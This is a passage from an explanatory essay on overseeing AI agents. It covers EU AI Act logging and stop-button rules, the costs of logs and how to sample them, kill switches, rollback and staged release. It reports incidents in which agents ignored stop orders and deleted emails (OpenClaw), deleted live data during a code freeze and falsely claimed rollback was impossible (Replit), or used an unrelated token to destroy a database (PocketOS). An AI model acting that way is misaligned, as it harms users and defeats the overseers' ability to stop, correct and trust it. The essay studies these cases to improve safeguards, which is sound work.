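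Many businesses may lack even basic records. Huang writes that nearly 80% of organisations using autonomous AI can't trace in real time what it is doing or who is responsible, and that only 28% can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor. Huang doesn't name the surveys behind these figures in the essay, so they are a rough indication at best.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people to identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission,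 *Article 26*). Both must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers the areas in Annex III of the Act, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists. They include recruitment and managing workers, judging creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and the AI systems that serve as their safety components. Refunding customers isn't in either group, so the shop probably wouldn't have to keep a log under these rules, but a business whose agent screens job applicants probably would.

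These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products. Legal 500 notes that a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities are treated differently. A firm that installs a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties.

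The delay came partly because technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Companies that design logs for the new rules therefore have little detailed guidance.

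Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't mention assumptions, doubts or rejected alternatives, so a log might comply even if the three fields that the refund agent writes were empty. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. It proposes a minimum record of how people and the system worked together. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks, which gives this reading some support, but regulators and courts haven't yet had to apply the rule.

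### What logs cost

Kolt cites a warning that agents may eventually produce thousands of words of reasoning per action. If the refund agent wrote 2,000 words about each order, the log for the run would contain two million words and take about 133 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Chan and colleagues suggest recording only summaries, samples or significant actions when the risk is low. That saves space, but a shop that logged only refunds above $100 would probably have no record of most of the pre-orders, which cost $50 on average.

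A complete log also contains customers' names, addresses and purchases. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents do more of people's work, records of what agents do will also contain more information about people, which governments or companies could misuse for surveillance. They suggest limiting what each reader can see. The shop could give the manager counts by product, let the clerk read entries without customers' names, and open full records only to investigate a particular loss.

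Some business customers prefer their AI provider to keep no logs. In 2024, one of Google's "no-logging" arrangements kept logs for 72 hours, so a shop that discovered its loss at the end of the month would have found them already deleted. Even six months can be too short. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent, whose mistakes may become visible only in how the company's workforce develops over years.

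Logs also record what supervisors do. If a manager approves a 100-line plan in four seconds, the log will show it. Her employer could use this to notice approval fatigue and reduce her workload, or to discipline her. A manager who expects to be disciplined may leave the plan open for ten minutes before approving it. A logged warning that she ignored would be evidence against her, so she may also prefer an agent that writes down no doubts, in which case logging would discourage objections.

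EU law covers part of this problem. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems for monitoring employees and evaluating their performance are also high-risk. An employer that used AI to rate reviewers from their logs might therefore take on a second set of duties.

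### Learning from a sample

People can learn from the log without reading all of it. Each month, the refund clerk could read a small sample of entries and check whether the manager would have wanted each result, as well as whether the agent followed its instructions.

He should sample by plan, because a random sample of actions can come mostly from one large job. Suppose the agent carried out 40 plans in a month: the refund order, with 1,000 actions, and 39 others with 20 actions each. If he picked 80 actions at random, about 45 would be refunds, and he would see nothing from about 16 of the smaller plans. Picking two actions from each plan would also give him 80 and would cover every plan. But two random refunds would include a pre-order only about half the time, so he should also check the most extreme case from each plan, which here is the parcel with the longest delay.

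When he finds a flaw, the manager can correct the rule before she uses it again. The money from the first run may be gone, but next month's refunds won't go to people who bought games early.

Over time, she can also use the samples to estimate how far to trust the agent's silence. Suppose she and the clerk review 50 finished plans and judge ten of them bad. The log shows that the agent objected to four of the ten bad plans and four of the 40 good ones. Half of its eight objections were justified, and six of the 42 plans it accepted silently (about 14%) were bad. She could also check in the log whether the agent had opened the relevant evidence in those six cases, which would help her decide whether it needs better information or more encouragement to speak up.

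Ten bad plans are too few to estimate precisely how often an agent objects to them. If it objected to four, its long-run rate could be between about 17% and 69% (a 95% confidence interval). The supervisor would need several months of samples to narrow that range, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. After a major update, she should treat the old rates as out of date and review more plans until she has new ones.

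## Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A log helps the manager with her next instruction, but sometimes she learns of a mistake while the agent is still working. For example, a customer might thank her for a refund on a game that arrived on time. She then wants the refunds to stop.

A stop mechanism, which people often call a kill switch, is any means of halting an agent from outside. For the refund agent, the options differ in who can use them, how fast they work and what they leave half done:

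| Method | Who triggers it | How fast it works | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | The manager, in the chat | When the model next reads its messages, and only if it complies | Hard to predict, because the agent chooses where to stop |
| Pause in the software that runs the agent | The manager, or whoever operates the software | Before the next action | An unfinished list, with the agent's place saved |
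| Withdrawal of credentials | Whoever controls the payment account | At the next payment request | An unfinished list, with the agent still running |
| Automatic limit | Software, under a rule that somebody set in advance | As soon as the agent reaches the limit | Everything beyond the limit |
| Termination of the process | Anyone who controls the computer | Usually within seconds | Possibly a payment that nobody has recorded |

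The table includes the typed request because supervisors tend to try it first. It isn't really a stop mechanism, since it works only if the agent acts on it.

A pause stops the harness from acting on the model's output until someone lifts the pause. The model can still generate text in the meantime. The pause doesn't reverse payments that have already gone out, so the manager may have to explain to some customers why others got their money.

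Withdrawing the agent's credentials for the payment account blocks its access to that account but lets it continue other work. The block fails if the payment system doesn't check permission at every request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from four other countries helped to write, warns about systems that check permission once at start-up and keep relying on that result. The block can also fail if the agent has or finds a second credential.

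Termination works even on an agent that ignores every other attempt to stop it, but it can cut the agent off between two steps. Suppose the agent refunds order 4417 and the process ends before it marks the order as refunded. If someone restarts the agent, it may refund the customer again, unless the payment company rejects a second refund on the same order. If the agent runs on another company's servers, the manager can't terminate it herself, and closing her laptop won't stop it.

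### The OpenClaw inbox

The safety researcher in Yan's example, whose agent deleted her emails without asking, was Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. In February 2026, she told OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved.

Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of them with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".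 An OECD incident database, in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails, though that figure comes from a summary written by a language model.

Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, and she believed the summary in her case had left out the instruction to wait. The same setup had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction.

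Her screenshots don't show whether the model read her messages. The harness may have held them back until the run ended, or the model may have read them and carried on. Either way, she was relying on the system that had already gone wrong. A pause button on her phone that made the harness stop running commands would have worked in both cases. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is only text in a conversation, which a later summary could also leave out.

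### The Replit and PocketOS databases

Jason Lemkin, the investor whose Replit agent deleted his records of executives in July 2025, had also clearly declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change anything. SaaStr, the organisation he was building the software for, reports that he repeated this eleven times in capital letters. But his orders were text for the model to read, and SaaStr says nothing in Replit's system could enforce a freeze. The agent was also working on live data, because Replit used one database for both testing and real customers.

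Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to Fortune (2025), announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true freeze, since it offers no protection once the user switches it off to let the agent work. Separate databases give firmer protection because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, even if it misreads its instructions.

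PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder Jer Crane, describes how. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The data was gone in nine seconds, along with the backups on the same volume.

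Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with most of this. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Crane writes that customers couldn't limit what a token was allowed to do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the website didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Railway recovered the data after Crane published his post.

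Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told that customer that deletions made by a program were immediate and permanent. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that these deletions now also wait 48 hours before taking effect.

Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the connected systems have to enforce the limits. He wants those systems to require a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and one with access to its user's inbox, as OpenClaw had, might approve its own request by email, so the confirmation has to go through a channel the agent can't access.

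Crane also prints a confession in which the agent lists the rules it broke. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* warns that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasoning. The deletion command is much better evidence, and both companies agree on what it was.

Yue, Lemkin and Crane hadn't ordered the deletions, and Yue and Lemkin had expressly told their agents to leave things alone. Because the agents made these errors themselves, the cases don't show what happens when an agent faithfully carries out a flawed plan. But a limit in a connected system works the same way whatever the agent's reason for acting, so Railway's 48-hour delay would also protect a customer who told an agent to delete the wrong volume.

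### The cost of a slow stop

Suppose the shop manager wants to refund everyone who bought a faulty game, but names the wrong game in her order. Every refund is now a mistake. The agent pays 40 refunds a minute at $60 each, and 20 minutes pass before someone notices, finds a person with access and halts it. The shop loses

40 × 20 × $60 = $48,000.

If the payment account halts automatically after 50 refunds, the most it can lose is

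50 × $60 = $3,000.

The agent reaches that limit in 75 seconds, so a person would have to notice the mistake and stop the agent within that time to do as well. Each further minute costs $2,400.

A slow stop also saves little under the original order. At 40 refunds a minute, the agent finishes the list of 1,000 in 25 minutes. Halting it after 20 minutes prevents about 60 of the 300 pre-order refunds, which saves $3,000 of the $15,000. An automatic halt after 50 refunds would limit the loss to about $750, the same as the monitor that checked batches of 50.

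The limit also interrupts good orders, which takes up the manager's time. If a check costs $20 of her time and prevents a $45,000 loss when the order is bad, it pays for itself as long as more than one order in 2,250 is bad and the check reveals the mistake. But if the account halts after every 50 refunds, she has to restart it 19 times to get through 1,000 refunds, and will probably stop looking after the first few. Halting once after the first 50 and then allowing a larger batch would make better use of her attention.

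The limit should apply to the payment account as a whole. If the agent can start ten copies of itself, and each copy has its own limit of 50, together they can pay out $30,000 before all of them halt.

### Proposals, guidance and law

*Practices for governing agentic AI systems* treats the ability to turn an agent off as crude but essential. It suggests that users should always be able to shut an agent down gracefully, completely or for one category of action, for example by revoking its access to financial accounts. The agent shouldn't be able to block the shutdown, and the user should also be able to stop any other agents it has started.

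The paper's main proposal for avoiding half-done work is for the agent to prepare a fallback before it begins. If an agent is inviting five people to a meeting and someone stops it after two invitations, a script it set up earlier tells those two that the meeting may not happen. The refund agent could similarly prepare a script that lists which customers have received money and holds back the apology emails to the rest. Preparing a fallback gets harder as the work becomes more complicated, and the paper acknowledges that a good one may sometimes need another agent to carry it out.

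If a user can't or won't stop a harmful agent, the company that provides it or the data centre that runs it could have a switch to do so. They would need to know roughly what they are running, which raises privacy problems. The paper also suggests automatic shutdowns, modelled on the circuit breakers that halt a stock market after a sharp fall, and time-outs that pause an agent after a set period until a person renews its permission. A five-minute time-out would limit the mistaken game refunds to $12,000 even if nobody noticed the mistake.

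Stopping an agent isn't always the safe choice. The paper gives the example of a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. Someone also has to take over the stopped agent's work. In another example, a company has enough staff to step in when its loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, but its operations stop when every copy fails at once. A stop button that halts every copy would have the same effect.

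OpenAI presented these as ideas with many open questions. Several now appear in the guidance that warns about stale permissions, released on 1 May by the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and the other agencies recommend that people be able to watch and interrupt an agent during a task, and that systems automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. An agent that is uncertain should by default stop and pass the matter to a person. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A shop that followed this advice strictly might not give an agent any access to its payment account.

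The EU's AI Act requires part of this for high-risk systems, though the amendment that delayed the logging rules also postponed this requirement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Both requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

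The article doesn't define a safe state, and what counts as one depends on the system. For a program that screens job applicants, it might mean that no rejection letters go out while the program is off. For the refund agent, which the law probably doesn't cover, it would mean that every payment has either been completed and recorded or not been started, which terminating the agent wouldn't guarantee by itself.

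### Undoing what the agent did

Once an agent has stopped, its supervisor may want to undo its work. Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. On Replit, the user picks a checkpoint to return to. Replit's *How to vibe code* says the rollback can restore files, the agent's memory, its tasks and, if the user ticks a box, the database. Neon, which supplies the databases, typically keeps up to seven days of change history. It can open a separate copy of the database as it stood at the checkpoint, so the user can look at the old data before deciding whether to roll back.

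Lemkin's agent told him that rollback was impossible, but he reported in a post that LatestLY reproduces that it had worked. A supervisor should therefore find out how to restore her data before she needs to, instead of asking the agent after it has deleted something. Restoring an agent's memory to a checkpoint may also remove whatever she has taught it since. If she had explained pre-orders to it after the checkpoint, she would have to explain them again.

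Rollback works on files and databases because everything that needs to change back is inside the system, but a refund sends money outside it. If the manager restores the shop's database to the morning of the refund run, the customers keep the money, but the records no longer show the refunds. An agent that starts again from those records could pay all 1,000 people a second time. The shop would also lose its records of any orders customers had placed since that morning.

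PocketOS had this problem when it restored a three-month-old backup. Its newer customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, the payment company, kept billing them. Crane spent a day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When an action can't be reversed, delaying it may be the next best option. The shop could hold each refund for 48 hours, as Railway now does with deletions. If the manager found her mistake on the first evening, she could cancel the whole run without losing any money. Customers would wait two days longer for their refunds, which most would probably accept. The delay would not help if the accounts department found the problem at the end of the month, and Neon's seven days would usually be too short as well.

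Delays can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon repeatedly tried to delete volumes and reported a fault to Railway because they still appeared in the list. The volumes were waiting out the 48-hour delay before deletion. An agent might similarly repeat refunds that haven't gone out yet, so the records need to show that a payment is pending.

Some actions can't be rolled back or usefully delayed. An apology email can't be unsent, and a second email withdrawing its promise may annoy customers more than the late parcel did. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* suggests that people approve such actions in advance, and says that actions they review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. It also helps if the agent does a trial run and drafts its emails before it sends anything, because the manager can discard both.

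### Releasing work in stages

In a staged release, the agent does a small part of the job, waits while someone checks the result, then does a larger part. The shop might pay 50 refunds, then 200, then the rest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend gradually giving an agent more access and independence as its record improves, and taking them away after failures.

The first stage can reveal a flaw only if it includes cases the flaw affects, and a small random sample can miss rare cases. If the agent worked through the list by release date, oldest games first, the first 50 orders might not include any pre-orders.

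Some faults also appear only at full scale. Yue had effectively done a staged release when she tried OpenClaw on a small inbox, but that inbox never triggered compaction, so she learned nothing about it. Her next stage could have been a few hundred real emails, with a limit on how many the agent could delete.

Waiting between stages helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Customers may well not complain about an unexpected refund, so the manager has to check the first 50 herself or ask the clerk to.

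### Knowing when to stop

A manager can use a stop mechanism to act on her own objection to an agent's plan. When the clerk asked her about pre-orders, the objection came from the person doing the work, and she learned something new from it. A stop button doesn't give her that information, so she has to find out some other way that the plan is bad before she can use the button.

Yue knew at once that something was wrong because she could see deletions she had never asked for. A manager who watches her agent pay 1,000 refunds sees what she ordered, so she has no reason to press even a perfect stop button. Pressing it saves about $12,000 of the $15,000 if a puzzled customer's email reaches her after five minutes, but nothing if she first hears of the problem at the end of the month.

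The automatic triggers in the guidance and the anomaly monitoring that Article 14 provides for would not help her much, because the agent is behaving as expected.

A fixed limit protects the money even when no one suspects a problem. But it halts every run after 50 refunds, good or bad, so the manager can't tell from the halt whether this plan is a bad one. If the screen shows only "Limit reached. Continue?", she will probably continue. If it also shows that 15 of the 50 refunds went to people who had pre-ordered a game, she has the information the clerk would have given her, though it comes from the payment records, not the stop.

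An agent that stops itself and says why is objecting. The agencies advise that agents stop and escalate when uncertain, but an agent can do this only if it has noticed a reason for doubt.
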